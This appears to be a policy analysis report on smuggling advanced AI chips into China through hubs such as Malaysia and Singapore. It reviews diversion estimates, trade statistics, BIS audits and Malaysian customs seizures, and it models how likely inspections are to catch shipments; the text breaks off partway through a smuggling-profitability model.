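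Cases become public long after the alleged conduct. Earthmade's alleged shipments took place in 2023 and 2024, and the indictment came in September 2026. The Super Micro and Aperia charges also concern servers sold no later than 2025. All of this alleged conduct predates BIS's November 2026 rule, and most of it predates Malaysia's own permit rule. If smugglers have changed their routes in response, the first indictments involving the new routes may not appear until 2028 or later.

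## How much is diverted: estimates and trade statistics

Nobody has counted the AI chips that smugglers have taken into China. Researchers estimate the number from known cases and assumptions about unknown ones, and their estimates range from about ten thousand chips in a single year to a couple of million overall. Researchers often report computing power in H100-equivalents, or multiples of one Nvidia H100. A newer B200 is about 2.5 H100-equivalents, and the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia sold legally in China until April 2025, is about 0.15.

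### Epoch AI's estimate

The most detailed estimate comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI computing. Its median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been diverted to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This counts hardware that physically entered China and excludes servers that Chinese companies rent abroad.

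Epoch AI estimated the flow of smuggled chips separately at two points: where they leave legitimate supply chains and where they reach buyers in China. Both estimates used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for every uncertain input and records the spread of results.

On the supply side, Epoch AI listed alleged diversions from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025. They total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro case (141,000 H100-equivalents) and Megaspeed (111,000) account for almost 90% of that computing power. The Megaspeed entry is the difference between two counts. Press reports said the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. The missing 50,000 could be in China, in storage, or at a site Nvidia did not visit.

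Epoch AI therefore let the number that Megaspeed diverted range from zero to 50,000. For Super Micro, it assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers went to China. It reduced all the figures by roughly another fifth to account for inaccurate reporting, then divided by about 25%, the share of diversion it thinks is detected. This gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

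Epoch AI also made an estimate from the selling end, multiplying the number of sellers of banned chips in China by the number of chips each one sells. It assumed that there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, and that most sold between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, with a higher ceiling for the months in 2025 when the United States also blocked the H20. It then raised the result slightly to account for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate was 700,000 chips, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

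Epoch AI then averaged draws from the two simulations, giving more weight to the supply-side one because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median was still closer to the resale figure because a few very high draws pulled the averages up. Averaging also narrowed the interval, which would be fully justified only if the two methods' errors were independent. The methods share some evidence, including five cases that appear on both lists, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

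### How much depends on the detection rate

The supply-end calculation can be roughly approximated without a simulation. Adding the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges for Super Micro and Megaspeed to the smaller cases, then subtracting a fifth of the sum, gives about 150,000 H100-equivalents of observed diversion. If authorities and journalists detect 10% of all diversion, the total is 1.5 million. At 25% it is 600,000, and at 80% it is about 190,000. Changing only the assumed detection rate therefore produces totals that span almost all of Epoch AI's interval for this method.

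Epoch AI puts the plausible detection rate at 10% to 80% in its main text but 10% to 60% in a note. Using 60% would raise the lowest of these totals to 250,000. Its central value draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, where authorities detect about 25% and 33% of cases respectively. Epoch AI reasons that detection should be higher than for drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. This is sensible, but a tax agency can measure what it misses by auditing some taxpayers at random, and no government has published a comparable check of chip buyers.

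Dividing by 25% also quadruples any error in the cases. If Megaspeed diverted nothing, the rough total falls from 600,000 to about 430,000. If all 50,000 missing chips went to China, it rises to about 780,000. Megaspeed has commissioned a chip count from a law firm, and the result could shift the estimate for all of China by a few hundred thousand.

Dividing a case as large as Super Micro's by 25% is also a problem, because it assumes that undiscovered smugglers moved three times as much. This may be right if there are many smaller groups, but the estimate is too high if the biggest operation was also the easiest to notice.

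### What the later estimates borrowed

Epoch AI takes much of its resale method from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In 2023, the same two researchers gave even odds that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips into China in 2024. Their 2025 paper puts the median estimate for 2024 at around 140,000.

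One estimate is based on a Wall Street Journal report of about 70 sellers openly advertising banned chips, 25 of whom its reporters had verified, and allows for the true number of sellers being half or double 70. Each seller might sell 17 to 1,000 chips a month. Seventy sellers would therefore sell about 14,000 chips a year at the low end and 840,000 at the high end, so the result depends mostly on how much a typical seller sells. News reports are a poor guide to this because journalists are more likely to hear about large orders, while the largest operators may not advertise at all.

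Grunewald and Fist also gave a 20% chance that, alongside the smaller sellers, cloud companies in Southeast Asia had acted as fronts in 2024, buying chips directly and secretly sending some on. They admit that they concentrated on how large-scale smuggling could succeed, and so probably underestimated its difficulties. As a check, they searched three Chinese websites and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. They call these data patchy and probably unreliable, since some listings may be fake.

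ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, published the next estimate in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* It added the full CNAS figure of 140,000 chips for 2024 to its own simulation for 2025. It counted each of the CNAS chips as an H100, although about a third were older A100s in the CNAS model. Epoch AI converts the same CNAS result to only about 103,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges.

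| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% interval | Taken from earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | About 20,000 to 800,000 chips | None of the 2024 total |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million | CNAS total for 2024 |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million | CNAS seller numbers and sales volumes, for the resale method |

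The three estimates therefore don't independently confirm each other. If many of the 70 sellers were the same few people running several online shops, all three would be too high. Epoch AI's supply-end figure of 530,000 is the best cross-check because it doesn't use seller numbers, but its detection rate is so uncertain that it could fit almost any total. Later studies may also borrow Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, because Epoch AI added it to its wider data on who owns AI chips in April 2026 (Epoch AI, *Changelog*, 2026), and researchers who use those data will rely on it too.

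The estimates also differ on smuggled chips' share of China's computing power, largely because they define the total differently. Epoch AI's 660,000 would be roughly a third. ChinaTalk's 452,000 is about a sixth of its total of 2.8 million, which includes about a million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad. Without the rented chips, ChinaTalk's share rises to a quarter. A companion article also reached a total of about 2.8 million, working backwards from the computing needs of Chinese AI models. That supports the overall total, but the two figures would still roughly agree if the smuggled part were twice as large or close to zero.

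In November 2026, the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China, a much higher figure. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* divides this total by each chip's rated power, which gives 1.5 million chips if all were B200s and 2.1 million if all were H200s. That is roughly 2.1 to 3.8 million H100-equivalents, above the top of Epoch AI's interval. Some of the hardware may have arrived in 2026, after the period Epoch AI's estimate covers. SemiAnalysis has not disclosed a chip count, and if its gigawatts include power for cooling and the rest of each server, the number of chips would be smaller. Without more detail, its estimate does not outweigh Epoch AI's.

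### Billed to Singapore and delivered elsewhere

Nvidia billed $23.7 billion, or 18% of its revenue, to Singapore in the year to January 2025, according to the data site Voronoi (2025). Grunewald and Fist thought it unlikely that Singapore and its neighbours needed so many chips, since only about 300 AI companies had started in all of Southeast Asia between 2013 and 2024. They inferred that a reasonable share of the chips was going to China.

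But this figure is based on billing addresses. Many customers have offices in Singapore that pay for products going to the United States and other Western countries, as an Nvidia spokesperson explained in The Star's *Nvidia expected to abide by US export curbs, Singapore laws, says ministry* (2025). Products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue, according to *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls* (2025), from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry. Heijmans (2025), reporting for Bloomberg, adds that this applied to the three months to October 2024, when Singapore's share of billing was 22%. Nvidia's own figure for deliveries is less than 2%, but it covers the full year, so the two are compatible. On the annual numbers, at least $21 billion of goods billed to Singapore went elsewhere.

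Most of the gap seems to have an innocent explanation. In a filing quoted by Wccftech, Nvidia stated that US-based customers had placed over 99% of the orders for controlled data-centre chips billed to Singapore, so few of these chips could have been sold directly to Singaporean front companies. The filing is weaker evidence about servers, because a US-based customer could be a server builder that sells to someone else. The Singaporean delivery figure may have the same weakness, because it covers products sold by Nvidia, while the servers in the Aperia cases came from Dell, Super Micro and Asustek.

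Nvidia no longer reports revenue by billing location. In the autumn of 2025 it began to report revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters, and Nvidia's *Segment Information* (2026) recalculates earlier years on that basis. Customers headquartered in China, including Hong Kong, account for $25.0 billion of revenue in the year to January 2025, compared with $17.1 billion billed there. Chinese companies therefore seem to have paid for nearly $8 billion of Nvidia products through offices elsewhere. Much of this could be H20s and other chips that needed no licence, so it is not a measure of diversion.

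The new basis is even less helpful than the old one for tracing diversion. Super Micro's purchases count as American revenue wherever its servers end up. Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers in the following year was for end users in the United States and Europe. The remainder, which could be up to $10 billion, has no published breakdown by country.

### What customs records can show

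Suppose Nvidia sells chips to a Taiwanese server builder and bills the builder's Singapore office. The builder sells the finished server to a Malaysian distributor, which flies it to Kuala Lumpur and then diverts it to Hong Kong.

| Statistic | Where the sale or server appears |
|---|---|
| Nvidia revenue by billing address | Singapore |
| Nvidia revenue by customer headquarters | Taiwan |
| Taiwan's exports | Sent to Malaysia |
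| Malaysia's imports | Arrived from Taiwan, or no entry if it stays in a free trade zone |
| Malaysia's re-exports | Sent to Hong Kong if the distributor declares it honestly; otherwise under a false description or not at all |

Adding these figures together would count the same hardware several times. They also value different things, since Nvidia's revenue covers the chips while customs statistics cover the whole server. International customs codes group AI servers with other computers, so analysts have to guess from price or weight how much of a rise in Taiwanese or American exports to Malaysia is AI hardware.

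Imports into the hubs have been large. Relative to GDP, Singapore ranked third in the world for AI chip imports, Malaysia fourth, Thailand fifth and Indonesia eighth, according to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*. He concludes that demand that used to go to China moved to these countries. This is plausible, but a server that stays in Johor and is rented to a customer in Shenzhen leaves the same import record as one that a smuggler later flies to Shenzhen. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent more than twice as much computing power abroad as smugglers have brought in, with Southeast Asia the largest source, so rental could account for much of the surge in imports.

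Re-export records should be more direct evidence. C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched commercial shipping data and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that it believes went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, according to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that nearly forty times that amount was diverted in about three weeks.

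This figure is low partly because C4ADS counted only shipments whose records named the chip, as Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* explains. That count misses chips that smugglers declared as something else. Some of the 50 shipments may also have been legitimate, since Vietnam has chip-testing plants and processors often cross borders for testing. Investigators can use these records to identify companies, but not to estimate the size of the trade.

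### Nvidia's denial and the later finds

Nvidia told The Information that it had seen no evidence of smuggling and considered such claims "far-fetched", according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*. By October 2026, it was instead arguing that the quantities were trivial. A spokesperson put diversion at "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases" and compared it with tens of millions of Nvidia chips in approved countries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

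Nvidia's position is closer to Epoch AI's than it sounds. Nvidia counts diversion that has reached the courts, and Epoch AI adds an allowance for undetected or unprosecuted cases. They also compare diversion with different totals. Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 is only about 3% of the world's AI computing power, but a small share of the global market can still add a lot to China's supply. China's total is the better comparison because the controls are meant to limit that supply.

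There is evidence of diversion, contrary to the claim that there was none. An Israeli security firm, Lava, identified 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips in the network of state-owned China Telecom through monitoring software that was visible from outside. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia Pares Gains As Report Traces Shipment Of Restricted AI Blackwell Chips* (2026) reports that in late November Bloomberg found two Chinese companies listing Blackwell systems in financing documents. One had pledged a 72-chip rack as collateral for a $14 million loan, and Bloomberg traced the rack's serial number to Gigabyte through a public warranty database. According to Il Giornale's *Nvidia, trovati in Cina i chip esportati illegalmente*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued that such racks, which stand two metres tall and weigh a tonne and a half, were too bulky to smuggle.

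These finds are still far smaller than the estimates, and a sceptic could reasonably count that against the estimates, because several hundred thousand smuggled chips should leave many loan documents, tenders and repair records. But owners of banned hardware have good reason to keep it out of public files, and nobody knows what fraction of China's data centres Lava or Bloomberg could see. Reports that Chinese developers still train models on leading Nvidia chips, such as an analyst's remarks in The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026), do not confirm the estimates either, because the developers could be renting the chips.

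A cautious lower estimate, which doesn't depend on a detection rate, is just under 60,000 H100-equivalents. It includes the smaller cases on Epoch AI's list and, from the Super Micro case, only the $510 million that prosecutors tie directly to China. It leaves out Megaspeed. Some of those allegations may fail, but the true total would be that low only if the authorities had caught nearly every smuggler. A total in the hundreds of thousands seems more likely, although it is hard to tell from the evidence whether it is closer to 200,000 or a million.

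### The chips that Washington approved

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved 879,868 Nvidia H200s and AMD MI325Xs for Chinese companies between December 2025 and 11 May 2026, out of 3.4 million requested, according to licence records described in Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026). An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so the approvals come to roughly 880,000 H100-equivalents, a third more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025.

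Very few of these chips seem to have arrived. None had by May, and in July a Commerce Department official told Congress that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. The licence total therefore counts chips approved for sale, whereas the smuggling estimates try to measure hardware already in the country. If suppliers had delivered every approved chip, the licences would have added more computing power in a few months than smugglers probably did in two years. Smuggled Blackwells would still have been valuable, because they are faster than any chip BIS approved.

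### No reliable split by hub

None of these estimates shows how much is diverted through Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or the UAE. Epoch AI groups its cases by alleged smuggler, and in the largest case prosecutors say only that the buyer is in "Southeast Asia". The Aperia servers went from Singapore to Malaysia, so adding up separate totals for each hub would count them twice. Estimates based on sellers in China cover chips that have already arrived, and the route those chips took may be impossible to reconstruct. Grunewald and Fist based their number of possible cloud fronts on a search of Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam, which left out Malaysia, the country that appears most often in the court cases.

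Diversion routes also run outside the usual hubs. According to Tom's Hardware, Taiwanese prosecutors allege that one group declared Japan as the destination for 74 servers but sent them to China. A government deciding where to send inspectors has to rely on case files and import growth, both of which may point to the busiest or most closely watched country rather than the one with the most diversion.

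The November 2026 rule should improve part of the data. Licence applications and monthly reports on exempt shipments will give BIS a count of the chips going to each of the five newly controlled countries. Estimating diversion would still require finding out how many of those chips are actually in each country.

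## What inspection records and audits show

Two kinds of officials can check whether AI chips are at the location listed in their paperwork. Customs officers in a hub state can open cargo as it passes through, and American officials can visit the buyer and ask to see the machines. Auditors have examined the American visits in some detail, though mainly for exports to China and Russia. Much less is public about customs work in the hubs, where officials tend to announce seizures but not how much cargo they opened without finding a violation.

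### A customs check and an end-use check

Customs officers act under their own country's law and don't need American permission. At Kuala Lumpur International Airport, a Malaysian enforcement team can inspect a warehouse in the free trade zone, compare the boxes with the declaration and hold the goods. Its authority over AI chips comes from the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which covers the export, transit and brokering of goods with military uses. A July 2025 directive applied the act to the export, transshipment and transit of high-performance AI chips, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025). An officer who opens a box can discover a false description or a missing permit.

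An end-use check takes place at the premises of the buyer or a middleman. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024) explains that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises BIS to carry out these checks. But abroad, the officer also needs consent from both the host government and the company. In June 2025, for example, Commerce officials visited Megaspeed with the Singaporean authorities and interviewed one of its executives, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

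BIS specialists use shipping records, licence records and intelligence reports to choose which shipments to check. An export control officer then visits the company, tries to account for the goods and asks how the company uses them. A specialist rates the result, and a supervisor approves the rating. "Favourable" means the company is using the goods as permitted, and "unfavourable" means the officer found signs of a violation, such as diversion. "Unverified" means the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because the company refused to cooperate or had left its address.

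BIS told Senate investigators that about a quarter of checks end as unfavourable or unverified. The specialists pick suspicious buyers to check, and an unverified rating may only mean that an office was locked, so the figure is not an estimate of the share of all foreign buyers who break the rules.

Even a favourable rating may not show where the goods ended up. A check on a freight forwarder may confirm only that the firm handed them on properly, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a report on firearms exports by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. In the Earthmade and ALX cases, the companies in Malaysia and Singapore that dealt with the exporters were forwarders and shipping firms.

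BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Of these, 1,786 were post-shipment verifications and only 54 were pre-licence checks, in which an officer visits before shipment to find out whether the buyer is genuine. Since November 2026 BIS has had to decide licence applications from Malaysian-owned buyers. A pre-licence check could stop a front company from receiving the servers, but each one will also take up time that an officer would have spent checking goods already delivered.

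### What the auditors found

The most detailed audit is the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts*, issued in June 2026. The auditors examined all 642 post-shipment verifications that BIS had approved for exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. There were about 9.35 million such exports, or roughly 14,600 for every check. Even in 2023, the busiest year, the rate was 0.0125%. The auditors describe the rate as less than 1%, which is accurate but makes checks sound more common than they were.

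The 9.35 million exports include all goods, most of which need no licence. BIS must therefore have checked a larger share of the controlled goods, but the audit does not give that share.

BIS had left 99 of the 642 checks open in its case-tracking system. Officers had never carried out 23 of them, on goods worth about $1.75 million. In most of the other 76, an officer had made the visit, but the specialist had missed the deadline for submitting the result, which is five days for a bad result and ten for a good one. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year. Because of these delays, BIS failed to open preliminary investigations after five checks and to put Chinese companies on its internal watch list after 13. The system could not alert anyone to overdue work, and managers learned of the backlog only from the auditors.

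BIS accepted both of the auditors' recommendations but disputed their conclusion that its enforcement was inadequate, noting that end-use checks are only one part of enforcement. The objection is reasonable, since the best evidence of chip diversion so far has come from criminal investigations. But end-use checks achieve little if nobody acts on the results.

The audit does not measure enforcement in hub states. The 9.35 million exports exclude servers declared for Malaysia, even those that later reach Shenzhen, and the 642 checks exclude visits to data centres in Johor. BIS probably has the same follow-up failures there, because it uses the same case-tracking system for end-use checks everywhere. There seem to be no comparable published figures for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or the UAE. According to RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities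 Under Scrutiny* (2026), the inspector general opened an evaluation of BIS's oversight of advanced chips on 20 November 2026, which may fill some of the gap.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (May 2026) reviewed controls on Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023. It is relevant to transshipment hubs because Russia gets many of its Western chips through third countries. The auditors found weaknesses in how BIS chose high-risk shipments, recorded the results and pursued possible violators. BIS agreed with four of their six recommendations.

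The Senate investigators had already found large gaps in where BIS made checks. Over the same two years, BIS made 1,304 checks related to Russian diversion, but only five in Armenia and none in Georgia. Four American chipmakers' combined exports to those two countries had nearly doubled between 2021 and 2022. BIS could have seen this increase in trade data, but it had too few people to investigate it.

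In some countries, the people who make the checks also promote trade. When BIS has no staff of its own available, it asks diplomats or staff of the International Trade Administration, the Commerce Department's export-promotion arm, to do them. These trade staff made 14 firearms checks in fiscal 2021 to 2023, about 5% of the total, according to GAO. In 11 of the 14, the official was also responsible for recruiting foreign buyers for an American gun show. In two, the official signed up the company under inspection as a delegate while completing the check.

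These figures concern firearms. Trade staff mostly do checks where BIS has no officer nearby, so they may do few of the chip checks in Southeast Asia. BIS officers also sometimes help with trade promotion, although the Commerce Department does not consider this a conflict.

GAO also found that BIS took an average of 91 days to complete a post-shipment firearms check, from opening the file to closing it. The target for the visit itself is 60 days from the request. Even a visit that met this target might come too late for AI servers, since many of those in the Super Micro case allegedly went to China within about three weeks. Finding the servers missing would give the officer useful evidence, but it would not stop the diversion.

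### How many officers BIS has abroad

The head of BIS, Kessler (2026), told a House committee in July 2026 that the agency had 25 enforcement officials overseas and asked for enough money to have 65 (*FY27 BIS Budget*). Under this request, the whole enforcement unit would grow from 299 positions to 669.

Some of the 25 may not be export control officers. BIS had 12 such officers in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Export control officers made about 88% of the checks in fiscal 2025, so 12 officers would have averaged about 135 checks each, or two to three a week. They also had to deal with foreign governments and explain American rules to companies.

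The July testimony does not give the number of officials who cover Southeast Asia. The December 2024 Senate report lists 11 export control officers in nine countries, including Singapore and the UAE but not Malaysia, Thailand or Indonesia. If every listed country had at least one officer, Singapore could have had at most three. Each officer also covers an area beyond the host country, so the Singapore post may also cover Malaysia and Thailand.

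BIS sends a pair of agents from the United States to countries outside any officer's area, where they make 25 to 30 checks in a week. In 2024 BIS could afford to visit such a country only every two or three years. The trips generally take place between May and September, according to GAO, and take weeks to arrange. The agents therefore rarely make pre-licence checks, which BIS wants within 14 days of a request.

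Congress has not yet decided whether to pay for more export control officers. For fiscal 2027, the administration requested $450 million for BIS, including funding for 40 more officers abroad, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill would provide $414.2 million, according to a summary released in November, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. A year earlier, the administration requested $303 million and the House committee backed it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025), but Congress provided $235 million.

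Neither the House nor the Senate had passed a bill funding BIS by late November. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that a stopgap law keeps spending largely at 2026 levels until 11 December, and that the White House budget office is preparing for another that would last until 31 March 2027. BIS may therefore have to handle the first months of licence applications from Southeast Asia with roughly its current staff.

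More money would not solve all of BIS's staffing problems. The bureau last planned for its whole workforce in 2016, according to a second GAO report from 2025, also called *Export Controls*. BIS has fewer than 200 special agents, and RedState, a partisan site citing *The Atlantic*, reports that three or four at a time were guarding Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department acknowledged the temporary assignments and said Lutnick had faced serious threats.

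Former officials also allege that their superiors ignored what the checks found. One told CBS News, in *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, that BIS officers had found suspicious activity at Southeast Asian sites that received Nvidia chips, but that no action followed. According to CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, investigators grew so frustrated that they began taking cases to the FBI. The sources are anonymous, and Lutnick's spokesman calls the allegations of interference "completely false". The published audits also found poor follow-up, but in earlier years, and the June audit attributed it to weak supervision and old software, so they do not settle whether superiors ignored the findings.

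### The seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport

On 5 June 2026 Malaysian customs officers inspected a warehouse in the airport's free trade zone and seized 72 servers containing advanced AI chips. The shipper had declared them as "computer components", according to Malay Mail's *Customs bust RM52.9m AI server syndicate at KLIA Free Trade Zone* (2026). Customs valued them at RM52.9 million (about $13 million), including duties and taxes. The servers had come from one Asian country and were bound for another. Officers called in the freight forwarder and, by late June, had detained one suspect, according to The Star's *Bid to smuggle AI chips worth RM52mil foiled in KLIA* (2026).

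Officers found another 30 servers in a warehouse in the same zone on 15 October. This time the declaration described them as electronic components, and customs valued them at RM49.5 million (about $12 million), according to The Straits Times' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says*. Each server was worth more than twice as much as those in June, so they may have held newer chips or more of them. Customs has not disclosed the type of chip, the country of origin, the recipient or the destination, which is most likely China.

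Customs suspects that one network was behind the June and October shipments and at least three others, all together worth more than RM100 million. The June and October seizures alone come to about RM102 million, so the others were probably small. AviationPros' *Malaysian Airport Customs Seize $12.1 Million in Suspected Smuggled AI Chips* says no arrests had been reported in the October case by 28 October.

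Customs has not said what prompted either inspection. After the June seizure, its officers knew of a suspect network, a location and a method of false declaration. That knowledge may have led them to the October shipment, which would suggest good follow-up, but a tip or a lucky choice of warehouse could also explain it. Officers also have other reasons to open boxes of computer parts. Five days after the June seizure, they found vape cartridges that they suspect contained methamphetamine, hidden in computer casings declared as spare parts.

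The seizures prove that officers can find AI servers in transit, but not how many servers they miss. The interception rate is the number of smuggled servers seized divided by the number sent, and nobody knows how many were sent. The 102 servers in these two cases would be about 10% of the total if smugglers sent 1,000 through the airport in 2026, and about 1% if they sent 10,000.

A rise in seizures is just as hard to interpret. In July 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said his ministry, working with police and customs, had found no evidence of chip smuggling (The Vibes, *MITI finds no evidence of AI chip smuggling, says Tengku Zafrul*, 2025). Customs made its two large finds within the next 15 months. Smugglers may have become more active, or Malaysia's new permit rule may have given officers a reason to look.

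### What random checks can catch

Suppose that customs officers open a random share *p* of all consignments and a smuggler sends *n* of them. Each consignment has a probability of 1 − *p* of passing unopened, so all of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that officers open at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With 1% of consignments opened and 50 shipments, this is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. The table gives the result for other values.

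| Share of consignments opened | 10 shipments | 50 shipments | 200 shipments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | Nearly 100% |

The chance of at least one check is 39%, but officers would open an average of only half a consignment out of the 50. If the smuggler can absorb the loss of a seized shipment and continue, 99% of the goods get through on average. If the first find leads investigators to shut down the whole operation, an average of about 39 shipments get through instead of 49.5, so following up the first find stops about ten more shipments on average than seizure alone. A smuggler can also put more servers into fewer consignments, which lowers the chance of any check but means losing more servers if a consignment is seized.

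The formula also assumes that an officer who opens a box recognises what is in it. If officers recognise a restricted server only half the time, the chance of at least one discovery in 50 shipments drops from 39% to 22%. This is a realistic worry, because an officer may not be able to tell which chips a server contains. The paperwork may not help, since a single customs heading covers everything from laptops to AI servers, as Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia* explains.

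A site visit can also miss a violation if the operator moves the machines a month later or presents false evidence, as the Super Micro defendants allegedly did. Counting the servers won't reveal forbidden rentals either.

Targeting inspections helps much more than modestly increasing random checks. If an airport handles 100,000 consignments a year, 50 of which contain diverted servers, and its officers can open 1,000, random checks would find one bad consignment every two years on average. Officers might instead flag consignments by signs of risk, such as a new company re-exporting heavy computer equipment soon after it arrived. If they flagged 5,000 consignments, including 40 of the 50 bad ones, opening 1,000 of those would find about eight a year, 16 times as many for the same work. They would still open about 992 innocent consignments, whose owners might complain about the delay.

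That result depends on the quality of the warning signs. If smugglers learn what officers look for and only five of the 50 fall into the risky group, the expected number of finds drops to one. A tip that names a consignment is more useful than warning signs because officers can go straight to it. Singapore's Aperia investigation began with a tip, but a customs service can't control when tips arrive.

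Some random checks would still be worthwhile because they can measure what targeting misses. If officers opened 3,000 consignments at random, recognised everything inside and found no diverted servers, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 contained any. At a large airport, that upper limit could still allow hundreds of smuggled consignments a year, but seizures, however many, cannot establish an upper limit at all.

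### What weak capacity means in each hub

Governments often describe a hub's inspection capacity as weak without saying what is missing. A hub needs enough staff to open a suspicious consignment before its flight leaves, including some who can recognise a restricted chip. It needs data that link imports with re-exports and, ideally, with the end user named to the supplier. Its law must let officers open and hold cargo that is only passing through. It also needs investigators who can trace a shipment's owner after a seizure and prosecutors who can bring a case.

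Malaysia's clearest gap is in data. In March 2025 the trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, admitted that Malaysia did not know the location of the servers sent from Singapore in the Aperia case, according to Portfolio's *Nvidia-botrány* (2025). In late 2026, his successor was still asking Nvidia for a list of Malaysian buyers.

Malaysian officers now have the power to stop AI chips in transit under a directive covering chips that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* points out that it is unclear how strictly Malaysia will act when the buyer is a Chinese technology company with a commercial use for the chips. A permit application must include a re-export licence from the originating country, so Malaysian officials can rely on BIS's judgement, but only when the exporter applies for a permit.

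The evidence on Malaysian staff and expertise is mixed. The airport seizures suggest that at least one team is competent. Customs had installed 66 new scanners across the country by September 2024 and was still replacing obsolete ones, according to The Sun's *Mesin pengimbas bagasi berteknologi tinggi perkasa kawalan pintu masuk negara*. But these are baggage scanners, which customs uses mainly to find drugs, and they may show a server without showing the chips inside.

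Corruption could undo much of this. The Sun reports that anti-corruption officers investigating suspected vape smuggling around the same airport arrested 14 people, including six customs officers. Nothing connects that case to AI chips. Malaysia's follow-up on chips remains largely untested because the airport investigations are still open.

Singapore is much stronger on follow-up, as the Aperia prosecutions show, and it hosts a BIS officer. But it has had no general power to enforce American export controls and no reliable access to suppliers' records abroad. The Aperia case began with a tip, so it reveals little about how well Singapore inspects cargo.

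Thailand is harder to judge. It had no resident BIS officer in 2024. If the intermediary in the Super Micro case was a Bangkok firm, as the press has reported, the servers may have passed through Thailand without anyone stopping them. Thai customs may have lacked the staff, data or legal grounds to act, but the US indictment does not specify which.

Even less evidence is available for the UAE. BIS had an officer there in 2024. Its July 2026 decision to relax the rules for approved buyers does not show how often Emirati officers open transit cargo or what they find.

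## What models of smuggling and enforcement predict

Customs officers can end AI chip smuggling by stopping enough shipments to make it unprofitable. The number they need to stop depends mainly on how much more the chips sell for in China and what smugglers lose in a seizure besides the chips. Simple models can estimate this number, and can also suggest when a hub government will choose to inspect shipments and where the smuggling will move if it does. Most of the inputs are guesses, so the models are more useful for predicting the direction of an effect than its size.

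### When smuggling stops paying

Suppose a smuggler buys chips for $1 million and can resell them in China for *m* million. Officers seize the goods with probability *q*, and the smuggler loses nothing else. The smuggler then takes in (1 − *q*) × *m* on average for every 1 spent, and breaks even when

*q* = 1 − 1/*m*

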